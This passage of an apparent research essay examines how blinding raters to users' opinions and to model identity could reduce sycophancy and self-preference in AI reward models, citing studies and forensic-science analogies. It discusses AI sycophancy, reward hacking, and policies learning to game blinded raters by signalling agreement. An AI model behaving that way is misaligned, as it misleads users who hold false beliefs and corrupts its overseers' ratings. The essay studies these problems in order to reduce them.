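If the reward model alone is right 60% of the time, the suggestion helps once users are right more than about 48% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, users have to be right more than about 84% of the time. This agrees with the economists' models, in which a cue helps most when the judge has little other information. The independence assumption is doubtful, since questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. The researchers also did not train a policy on these scores. Their suggestions were separate sentences, which are easier to delete than an opinion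 that is part of a question's wording.

A judge may also defer to an opinion because of who holds it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second's answer in two ways. Either a user raised it as an objection after the first model had answered, or the first model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. The models were more likely to accept the rival answer when it came from a user. A casual "Are you sure?" followed by the rival answer also swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the user gave no reasons.

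Accepting the rival answer was often correct, because the researchers chose the questions so that the first answer was wrong about half the time. A higher acceptance rate therefore does not by itself mean lower accuracy. The side-by-side format changes the source of the objection, but it also means the model is no longer replying in a conversation. Still, the result suggests that a judge will defer less if the user's claim is presented as one of two candidate answers. Kim and Khashabi tested only the models' judgements and did not train a policy on them.

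Some opinions can't be deleted because the question is about them. Someone who asks who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, for example, has to say what they did. A rater could still judge the reply without knowing which person in the quarrel asked. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar method to study chatbots. It has a model judge a post as the conduct or opinion of a third party, then reply to the same post as if the user had written it.

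*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) includes a grading step that comes closer to a screen. To score an answer for sycophancy, an AI grader removes the details in the user's message that reveal their view, gets a new answer from the same model, and compares the two answers. In the Great Wall example, the edited message would only ask whether the wall is visible from the Moon. If the new answer is "no" and the original was "yes", the user's opinion probably changed the model's judgement, and the original answer gets a bad score.

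The grader always sees the user's opinion, which is hidden only from the model that answers. The grader can therefore still give credit for an explanation that suits the user's particular mistake, which a blinded grader could not do. Gaebler and colleagues chose to compare answers given with and without the opinion because their first version looked for signs such as praise, and penalising those could have discouraged praise that the user deserved. But the comparison only detects answers that change with the opinion, so it would not penalise a model that wrongly says "yes" in both cases.

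*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that needs no rater. The model answers a message without the opinion, then learns to give the same answer when the opinion is included. This can't make its answers more accurate than the ones it gave blind, and it may teach the model to ignore opinions that should affect its answer.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that several methods of training models for consistency reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. The suggested reason is that always agreeing with the user is a consistent way to behave. The risk should be smaller when the model learns from answers to messages that contain no opinion to agree with.

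*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested an AI judge that had to spot false answers without any source to check them against. Hiding the question as well raised the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to true and false answers, by 0.145, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it could see the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. With the question visible, it had apparently worked out its own answer and flagged anything that differed. These figures imply that hiding the question made it miss only about 5 percentage points more of the false answers. The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not have caused the whole difference.

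The effect of hiding information also depends on the judge. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) hid the raw output of an AI agent's tools, leaving only the agent's own account of its work. The main judge became no worse at telling runs apart (a change of +0.023, with an interval from −0.030 to +0.079). A smaller judge became worse by 0.047, with an interval that excluded zero. Neither study hid a user's opinion or trained a policy, but both suggest that developers would have to test blinding separately for each judge they use.

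### Hiding which model wrote the answer

The best-established form of blinding in AI rating hides which model wrote each answer. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a message, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one before learning their names. The site combines many such votes into a public ranking. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote, as double-blind review does for a university's reputation. But the voters write the messages themselves, so the site can't hide their own opinions from them.

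Researchers often blind AI judges in a similar way. In *SGHA* (2026), a study of systems that propose research problems, five models from different companies scored the proposals without knowing which method had produced each one. The researchers used the key linking proposals to methods only after scoring, much as an orchestra's personnel manager keeps the list of candidates' names.

The text of an answer can reveal which model wrote it. A model may say which company made it, so people running blind comparisons have to discard those conversations. Style is harder to remove. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026), which also used a blinded AI judge, notes that the wording of an explanation could sometimes reveal which version of the system had written it.

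Reward models respond to style even though they see no names. *One Bias After Another* measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and whether typical answers scored higher or lower. The correlations between typicality and score averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and language model. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. Some of the correlation could reflect quality, since a style may be typical of a model that writes good answers.

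The same difficulty affects research on self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own writing. A good model may give its own answers high marks because they are good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preference from quality by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

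Three judges gave their own selections significantly higher marks than other models' selections, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and two gave their own significantly lower marks. Much of this reflected differences in the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in its own favour, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how harshly each judge marked, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. Such a judge can look biased towards itself just because it doesn't mark down its own weak work.

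Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is zero. When Chae and colleagues included all ten judges and let the bias vary by judge, the average bias was not significant, but its standard deviation across judges was roughly half a point. Some judges may therefore have favoured themselves while others did the opposite.

A second experiment by Chae and colleagues showed that naming the source could distort scores. They paired selections that a judge had scored about equally when blind, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label was false half the time. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average, while its true source changed it by only 0.02. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

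Blinding would remove the effect of such a label. It is not known whether it would make judges more accurate, since a set of story ingredients has no correct score and Chae and colleagues trained no policy. The selections also carried weaker clues to the model behind them than ordinary writing does. A simple classifier could identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but the judges may not have noticed the pattern it used.

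The results for ordinary text are less reassuring. When Popov gave 90 AI-written texts neutral filenames, two of the three judges still favoured texts from their own company's model. The table shows this preference on a ten-point scale, adjusted for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. The last column shows how much higher a judge rated its own family's texts when the filename named that family instead of a rival.

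| Judge | Preference for its own family's texts, neutral filename | Extra marks for naming its own family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For all three judges, the text itself mattered more than the name on it, so hiding the name would leave most of the bias in place. The judges may have favoured their own writing without recognising it. Popov points out that a model writes in the way that best meets its own standards, so it will tend to rate text from the same model highly. If so, the judges prefer a certain style, much as the Gates Foundation's reviewers preferred broad words, and anonymity would not remove that preference.

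Popov recommends scrambling the information attached to a file before an AI judge sees it, but warns that watermarks and habits of phrasing are harder to remove. The effect of a filename can also depend on how the file reaches the judge. For one exam answer, a filename naming Claude raised Claude's mark by 0.69 points when it was part of the prompt, but lowered the mark by 0.28 points in a different setup where Claude opened an uploaded file.

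Small changes to the wording can help hide which model wrote an answer. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced two words in an answer with synonyms. AI judges became worse at recognising their own answers, and more accurate in cases where their own answer was the worse one. This measure of accuracy is selective, because anything that made a judge less likely to choose its own answer would improve accuracy in those cases, including random noise. A full test would also count the cases in which the judge's own answer was better.

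### Removing an "agreement" direction

If developers can't hide a cue, they can try to keep it from affecting the reward model's score. *One Bias After Another* does this by editing the model's internal calculations. A reward model converts each message and answer into a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the score. The researchers wrote messages ending with "I think the answer is" and a suggestion, then recorded the lists for answers that agreed with the user and for answers that didn't. They averaged the lists in each group, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents agreement. They then subtracted the part along this direction from every new list. For example, if a list had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction were (1, 0), the edited list would be (0, 4).

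The table gives results for GSM8K-MC, a set of multiple-choice school mathematics problems. It shows how often each reward model changed a correct judgment to match a wrong suggestion, and how often it changed a wrong judgment to match a correct suggestion.

| Reward model | Yielded to a wrong suggestion: before | After | Accepted a right suggestion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 24.6% |
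| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 42.2% | 69.1% | 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 22.3% | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 29.0% |

After the edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often and mostly stopped accepting right ones. All five edited models accepted right suggestions about as often as if they were picking one of the four options at random.

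The other question sets show a similar trade-off. Averaged over five models and four sets of questions, the edit reduced how often models accepted wrong suggestions from 44% to 38%, but it also reduced how often they accepted right ones from 51% to 27%. The researchers conclude that a single direction cannot separate agreement from useful signals because the two are too closely tied. This makes sense if users are often right, because a reward model then learns to treat agreement partly as a sign of truth.

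The same technique worked much better for length. Removing a length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised the rate at which it chose a long correct answer over an incorrect one from 56% to 76%. The edits for length, position and expressions of uncertainty lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, by less than one percentage point. The researchers did not run that test on the agreement edit or train a policy with it.

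### Training a reward model to ignore a labelled bias

A developer can also discourage the bias while training the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose one answer in each pair opens with "Yes, you are right" and is equally likely to be the first or the second. If the reward model always chooses that answer, its choice gives 1 bit of information about the phrase's position. If it chooses that answer 75% of the time, its choice gives about 0.19 bits, and at 50% it gives none.

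Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

I(choice; message and answers) − λ × I(choice; bias)

I stands for mutual information, and λ sets how heavily the bias counts. The first term rewards the model for learning the raters' preferences from the content. Neither term can be calculated exactly, so Li and colleagues use approximations. For the bias, they train a second, small network to predict which answer has the unwanted feature from the reward model's internal state. They train the reward model to make that prediction fail. Since the reward model calculates its scores from this internal state, the scores can't contain more information about the feature than the state does. The second network has to keep learning, because poor predictions would make the reward model look less biased than it is. This method can also detect more complicated patterns than the single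 linear direction removed in the Skywork and AllenAI edits.

Li and colleagues applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy. They report that it reduced the biases they targeted and that policies trained with the resulting reward models did better on a range of benchmarks. But benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge can't show whether a policy still gives in to a user who is wrong.

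The method needs a label for the bias in every training pair. Unwarranted agreement is harder to label than a stock phrase because the labeler has to know whether the user was right. If the label covers all agreement, training may discard the same useful information that the AllenAI model lost.

Mutual information is also a poor warning of small biases that can make a policy sycophantic. If a reward model chooses the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the mutual information is only about 0.007 bits, yet in the earlier worked example, strong training turned a bias of that size into 88% agreement.

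### A readable reward with a penalty for sycophancy

Gaebler and colleagues make the bias visible by replacing the single opaque score with a weighted sum of scores on written criteria. They turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI grader scores each answer on every criterion. The researchers then fit the weights so that the total predicts which answers an AI judge prefers. Anyone can read the resulting weights and change them.

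For one of their three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning the judge's preferences rewarded it even though the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. They then used the new total to pick the best answer to each message from a fixed set of candidates, and trained the model to imitate the chosen answers.

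Gaebler and colleagues tested the resulting policies by having them rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Both opinions are needed because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer anyway. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed at least 95% of the time with users on either side of a question about cats and dogs. On remote work, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 10%, so its answers there seem to depend less on the user's opinion.

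Increasing the penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. With stronger penalties, the gap became smaller than in any existing model the researchers tested for comparison. The models remained somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, since even a heavy penalty can't deter sycophancy that the grader misses. Averaging several gradings of each answer would reduce those errors.

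A smaller gap doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate. A policy that gave every poem three out of five would have no gap. Gaebler and colleagues tested knowledge and instruction-following after adjusting the weights for political lean and helpfulness. Scores stayed broadly stable, but those tests don't measure whether a poem's rating is right. Choosing from a fixed set of candidates also optimizes less strongly than reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new answers and may find ones the grader overrates.

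The same study includes an experiment that resembles a screen more closely, though the hidden cue is sex. The policy had to recommend to a person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers deliberately biased the preference data towards stereotyped recommendations. One of their criteria measures whether the model treats men and women differently, but none directly measures which sex benefits. The weighted sum therefore could not directly learn the stereotype.

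As the researchers added more bias to the data, policies trained with ordinary reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the weighted sum changed little. The difference also appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Gaebler and colleagues caution that some of the bias could remain if other criteria correlate with the stereotype. An equivalent experiment on opinions would bias the preference data towards agreement with users and give the reward model criteria that don't reveal which answer agrees.

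## Which lessons carry over to AI rating, and which do not

Audition screens and double-blind review hide information about the player or author being judged, whereas a user's opinion is information about the person who asked the question. The table compares the settings, with a separate row for blind comparison of AI models because the cue there is a model's name.

| Setting | Judge | Work judged | Hidden cue | What stays visible or audible | Later check on quality |
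|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra audition | Committee of players, often with the conductor | A musician's playing | Who is playing, and their sex | The sound | A trial period, at many orchestras |
| Double-blind peer review | Reviewers | A manuscript | Authors' names and institutions | Topic, style, references | Publication and citations, years later |
| Blind comparison of AI models | People or AI judges | Answers from different models | The models' names | Style | Questions with known answers |
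| Rating answers for training | People or AI judges | Answers from one model, as a rule | The user's opinion | The rest of the message, and traces of the opinion in the answers | Known answers for factual questions, little for advice or taste |

A model's name can bias a judge as an author's name can bias a reviewer, so the lessons of peer review apply almost directly. Developers should hide the name, but they should expect judges to get some clues to the model's identity from its style and to keep preferring certain styles.

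The fairness argument for blind evaluation doesn't carry over to hiding opinions from raters. An orchestra can defend a screen as equal treatment even if the jury loses a little information. But two answers to the same message usually come from the same model, so when a rater prefers the flattering one, the harm falls on the user, who gets a worse answer, rather than on a competitor. Developers therefore have to justify hiding opinions by showing that it improves the ratings or the policies trained on them.

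Screens may also change who auditions. AI rating has no equivalent effect, because a policy doesn't choose whether to be rated. But training adjusts the policy towards whatever raters reward, far more closely than a musician adapts to a jury, so a weakness in the blinding that hardly matters in an audition could matter a great deal in training.

### What to hide in four kinds of prompt

An editor can cut a name from a manuscript without changing the research, but cutting an opinion from a message may change the request.

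| Prompt | The user's message | What to hide | What the rater loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | I'm fairly sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it? | The guess and the confidence | The chance to reward an answer that clears up this user's mistake, and a hint if the rater can't check the facts |
| Persuasive essay | I think cities should ban cars from their centres. Write a speech arguing for a ban. | Only "I think" | Almost nothing |
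| Personal advice | I'm leaving my job to open a bakery, and I know it's the right decision. I have two children and eight months' savings. Any advice? | "I know it's the right decision" | How committed the user is, which affects what advice is useful |
| Feedback on the user's work | I spent a year on this poem and I think it's my best. Is it any good? | That the user wrote it, the year of work and the opinion | Whether the tone suits the person who will read it |

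Hiding the opinion makes most sense for the factual question and the poem, because the rater can still see everything needed to judge whether the answer is right. For the speech, the rater needs to know which side the user wanted in order to judge whether the speech argues for it well. Deleting "I think" from the prompt does no harm but probably helps little, since the rater's own view of cars is a more likely source of bias. A rater who opposes the ban might favour whichever speech concedes more to the other side, and editing the prompt wouldn't prevent that.

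Raters often need to know more about the user. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did roughly the reverse of blinding by giving judges extra information. They took 1,881 underspecified questions, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and had language models invent details about the user, such as high blood pressure. Judges compared answers with or without these details. When the details were included, AI judges agreed with one another roughly 3 to 10 percentage points more often, and human judges 3 to 5 points more often. The judges also relied less on surface features such as style, and the winner changed for some pairs of models.

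More agreement doesn't prove that the judges were more accurate. The people who saw the details also had to check each answer against every detail before choosing, which could have raised agreement by itself. But the AI judges had no such checklist, and their agreement rose at least as much.

Most of the added details were needs and circumstances, not beliefs about the right answer. This suggests that prompt editors should hide what the user thinks the answer should be and keep what the user needs from it. This rule won't settle every case. For example, Malaviya and colleagues include a category for political views, which they illustrate by asking whether the user is interested in the environmental or the economic side of a question. The user's reply would be a preference about content, but it would also hint at an opinion.

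The easy cases may be a minority. When Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five benchmark datasets, it labelled only 27% as needing a specific, concise answer and 76% as open-ended. A prompt could have more than one label.

Raters may be able to do part of the task blind when they judge advice. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias in the legal system, gives the example of an autopsy. The pathologist can't avoid seeing the dead person's race when examining the body, but can assess the X-rays without knowing it and say whether the injuries fit a fall. Similarly, one rater could check what an answer says about rents and food-safety rules without seeing the bakery message, while another reads the whole message and judges the advice. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI answers.

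### When the answer gives the opinion away

Even if an editor removes the user's opinion and authorship from the prompt, "you're right" in an answer reveals the opinion, and feedback on "your poem" reveals who wrote it. Removing the opinion from the prompt can also be hard. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. No single sentence states the opinion, so an editor would have to rewrite the question. In a long conversation, the user's view may emerge over several messages.

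The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much leakage a screen can tolerate. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5 log-odds on quality, and the agreeing answer gains 0.8 when the opinion is visible. These invented numbers describe a plausible case in which raters value accuracy but value agreement somewhat more.

| Share of the bonus that leaks | Lead of the correct answer | How often the correct answer wins |
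|---|---|---|
| 100% (unblinded) | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 43% |
| 75% | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 52% |
| 0% (fully blinded) | 0.5 | 62% |

The wrong answer's lead disappears when the leaked bonus equals 0.5, which is 62.5% of the full 0.8 bonus. If more than that leaks, the wrong answer still wins most comparisons. For example, a screen that leaks 75% of the bonus improves the ratings, but a reward model fitted to them would still score the wrong answer higher, so training would still favour it, though less strongly.

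Leakage could also be all or nothing, where some raters work out the opinion and give the full bonus and the rest give none. The threshold is then almost the same, at about 62% of comparisons. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies in which hiding authors' identities succeeded 53% to 79% of the time. If a screen failed as often with raters, in 21% to 47% of cases, the correct answer would still win 53% to 58% of comparisons.

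That comparison may be too optimistic, because training could increase the leakage. Suppose the policy can answer the Great Wall question in three ways: the correct answer, which scores 0.5 and is given 60% of the time before training; "Yes, it's visible", which scores 0 and is given 39% of the time; and "Yes, you're right, it's visible", which scores 0.8 and is given 1% of the time. Raters see a clean prompt but unedited answers, so only the third answer earns the bonus for agreement. Under the ideal result of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the share of "you're right" answers rises from 1% to 25% when the strength of training, β, is 10, and to 87% when β is 20. The plain wrong answer almost vanishes in both cases.

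This can happen even if the policy doesn't understand the screen, because the answers that reveal the opinion score highest. A developer who measured leakage only at the start would find it in 1% of answers and might conclude that the screen worked.

This prediction is untested and could fail. "You're right" is an odd reply to a neutral question, and raters might mark it down. The reward model must also be trained on enough such answers to learn that raters like them. But a developer who deletes the obvious phrases may leave subtler clues, such as a warmer tone when the answer agrees.

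Developers also have to decide which version of the prompt to give the reward model. If raters see the clean prompt but the reward model gets the full message, it may still learn from that message to treat agreement with the user as a sign of truth. Giving it only the clean prompt would prevent this.

Instead of hiding the user's opinion, developers can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing sycophancy above the starting model's level. Such a penalty avoids the problem of leakage, but developers need a reliable way to tell when an answer agrees with a false belief.

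### What more ratings can fix

Peer review's lesson about noise, that averaging doesn't remove a bias the raters share, applies to AI rating with little change. In the example above, collecting more unblinded ratings makes the result worse.

| Number of independent raters | Majority picks the correct answer, unblinded | Majority picks the correct answer, fully blinded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 62% |
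| 5 | 36% | 72% |
| 101 | 7% | 99% |

Blinding and extra ratings work best together. Before paying for more ratings, a developer should find out whether raters pick the better answer more than half the time.

### A randomised test with known answers

Uchida had to wait five years to see which conference submissions other researchers would cite, but an AI developer can choose questions whose answers are already known. For each question, the developer prepares one right answer and one wrong one, and writes a message in which a user states an opinion. The developer then randomly assigns each rater to see either the full messages or versions with the opinion removed. Both groups compare the same pairs of answers, much as the Cosyne reviewers scored the same submissions with and without names, and the developer counts how often each group chooses the right answer.

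The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to make about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the same two numbers used earlier to judge how small an effect the orchestra study could detect. If blinding leaks half the bonus, the proportions are 43% and 52%, and n is about 480. With the unrounded figures of 42.6% and 52.5%, it is about 390. A developer should therefore plan for roughly 400 to 500 comparisons in each group. A perfect screen, which raises the figure from 43% to 62%, would need only about 100, while one that leaks 75% of the bonus would need about 1,600.

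These numbers assume independent comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlated ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and the correlation between any two by the same rater is 0.05, the required number almost doubles, from 480 to about 940 comparisons in each group, or 47 raters. This would still be a small study compared with the trials in peer review.

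The test has to include both users who are right and users who are wrong. When the user is right, the correct answer gets the agreement bonus, so its lead is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion visible | 43% | 79% |
| Opinion hidden | 62% | 62% |

In this example, hiding the user's opinion lowers the raters' overall accuracy if users are right more than about 55% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average might reject blinding for that reason, which would probably be a mistake. If the user's opinion influences the rating, the policy learns to repeat it, and the user may take the repetition as independent support. Dror describes a similar problem in court. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect may lean towards a match, and the court then counts the eyewitness's evidence twice. The most useful answers are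 the ones that correct a user who is wrong, so developers should report the two columns separately.

The same test can measure leakage. Half the users hold each view, and after each comparison the raters in the blinded group guess which view the user held. If they are right 75% of the time, they may have known the view in half the cases and guessed in the rest. The question should be compulsory, unlike the one about authors at the computer science conferences. A third group of raters, who see clean prompts and answers edited to remove phrases like "you're right", would show how much of the leakage comes from those phrases.

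### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Sometimes a judge needs the information that might bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to look at the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. But crime-scene prints are often smudged, and an examiner who has seen the suspect's print may find matching features that aren't there. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) recount in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the original seven points in the crime-scene print to fit Mayfield's.

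Sequential unmasking controls when the examiner learns such a fact. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. In the original version, examiners could revise their first analysis as much as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They propose that examiners also state how confident they are before seeing the suspect's print, and that laboratories limit later changes, for example by capping their number or by allowing examiners to add features but not delete them. A laboratory could also require a second examiner to do a blind review before anyone changes a confident judgement.

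Ulery and colleagues had 170 practising examiners compare pairs of fingerprints, using software that made them mark the first print before seeing the second. In 90.3% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted at least one minutia (a point where a ridge ends or splits) after seeing the second print. Some of these changes were probably improvements, since examiners added features more often when both prints came from the same source, even when they didn't declare a match. In the one false match, though, the examiner had added almost all the matching minutiae after seeing the second print. A record of changes could have flagged that case, but one case isn't enough to show how reliable such a warning would be. The study also can't show whether the order prevents errors, because every examiner worked in the same order.

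Two experiments that did vary the order found no clear benefit. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, mostly without professional experience, assessed the risk that a fictitious sex offender would reoffend. A standard scale put his risk below average. Before or after using the scale, some participants also learned irrelevant facts that made him seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim.

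| When participants saw the irrelevant facts | Share whose final assessment departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Almost all the departures were upwards. Hiding the facts helped a great deal, but delaying them made little difference. The 4-point gap between the last two groups has a standard error of about 6 points, so delay may still help modestly. In the main analysis, the data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no effect as if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had used the scale incorrectly.

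*Blind to the Truth?* describes a similar experiment in which 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Background information strongly biased the overall judgement, and delaying it didn't reduce the bias. The information didn't affect the scores on the four criteria, whether it came early or late.

Critics of the risk experiment objected that sequential unmasking is meant to exclude irrelevant facts, not delay them. They also noted that participants were told the correct risk score, which real experts never are. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use facts that don't predict reoffending. They accept that researchers still need to test experts, and to test the whole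 procedure, including the record of changes. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against sequential unmasking as fingerprint laboratories use it, but better evidence that people who make a final judgement after learning everything will let the late information influence it.

### Judging accuracy before fit

Someone rating an AI answer has to decide both whether it is accurate and whether it suits this user. Ballantyne and Celniker similarly distinguish, in peer review, between checking whether a paper's methods and arguments are sound and judging how much it will interest the field. In the Great Wall example, the user's opinion matters only when judging whether the answer suits them.

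A developer could split the rating into two stages. The rater first sees the clean prompt and both answers, says which is more accurate and how sure they are, and can't change this choice later. The rater then sees the full message and says which answer would suit the user better. In the forensic experiments, the bias entered through the final overall judgement, so the developer should combine the two choices with a fixed rule instead of asking the rater for an overall judgement.

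The rule for combining the two stages matters as much as their order. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5 in the first stage, and the agreeing answer leads by 0.8 in the second because raters confuse fit with agreement. Adding the two stages puts the correct answer behind by 0.3, the same result as without blinding. The correct answer stays ahead only if fit counts for less than 62.5% as much as accuracy, the same threshold as for leakage. A stricter rule would use fit only to break ties in accuracy. That would suit factual questions, but it could rank a blunt reply to the poet above a kind one that is almost as accurate.

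Using different people for the two stages would prevent the second judgement from affecting the first, without the need to lock any answers. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018), a summary of research on handwriting and bloodstain analysis, lists a similar "case manager" system alongside sequential unmasking. The case manager knows everything about a case and gives each examiner only what the task requires. In AI rating, a language model could do this job by rewriting the prompts, though it might make mistakes or leave clues. Developers who use AI judges could run each stage as a separate request, so that the judge of accuracy never receives the opinion.

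Someone still has to decide what to reveal first, and experts may disagree. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review the evidence in a fictitious child abuse case. About 37% would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, and then read the suspect's statement. Another 31% would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some considered the recording the most objective evidence, while others worried that the child's emotions would sway them. Developers would probably find it just as hard to agree on which parts of a request for personal advice to hold back.

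The same forensic summary describes a simpler option, blind re-examination, in which a second examiner repeats key judgements without the biasing information. A developer could keep its usual rating process and send a random sample of its comparisons to blinded raters. Counting the disagreements would reveal little, because in the worked example two blinded raters would disagree 47% of the time through noise alone, and a blinded and an unblinded rater would disagree 52% of the time. Their direction is much more informative. The unblinded rater would choose the agreeing answer and the blinded rater the correct one in 36% of comparisons, and the reverse would happen in only 16%.

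Nobody appears to have tested two-stage rating, separate raters for accuracy and fit, or blind re-examination as ways to reduce sycophancy in a trained policy. Blind re-examination would be the easiest to try, because it needs only a second set of ratings and doesn't change the training data.
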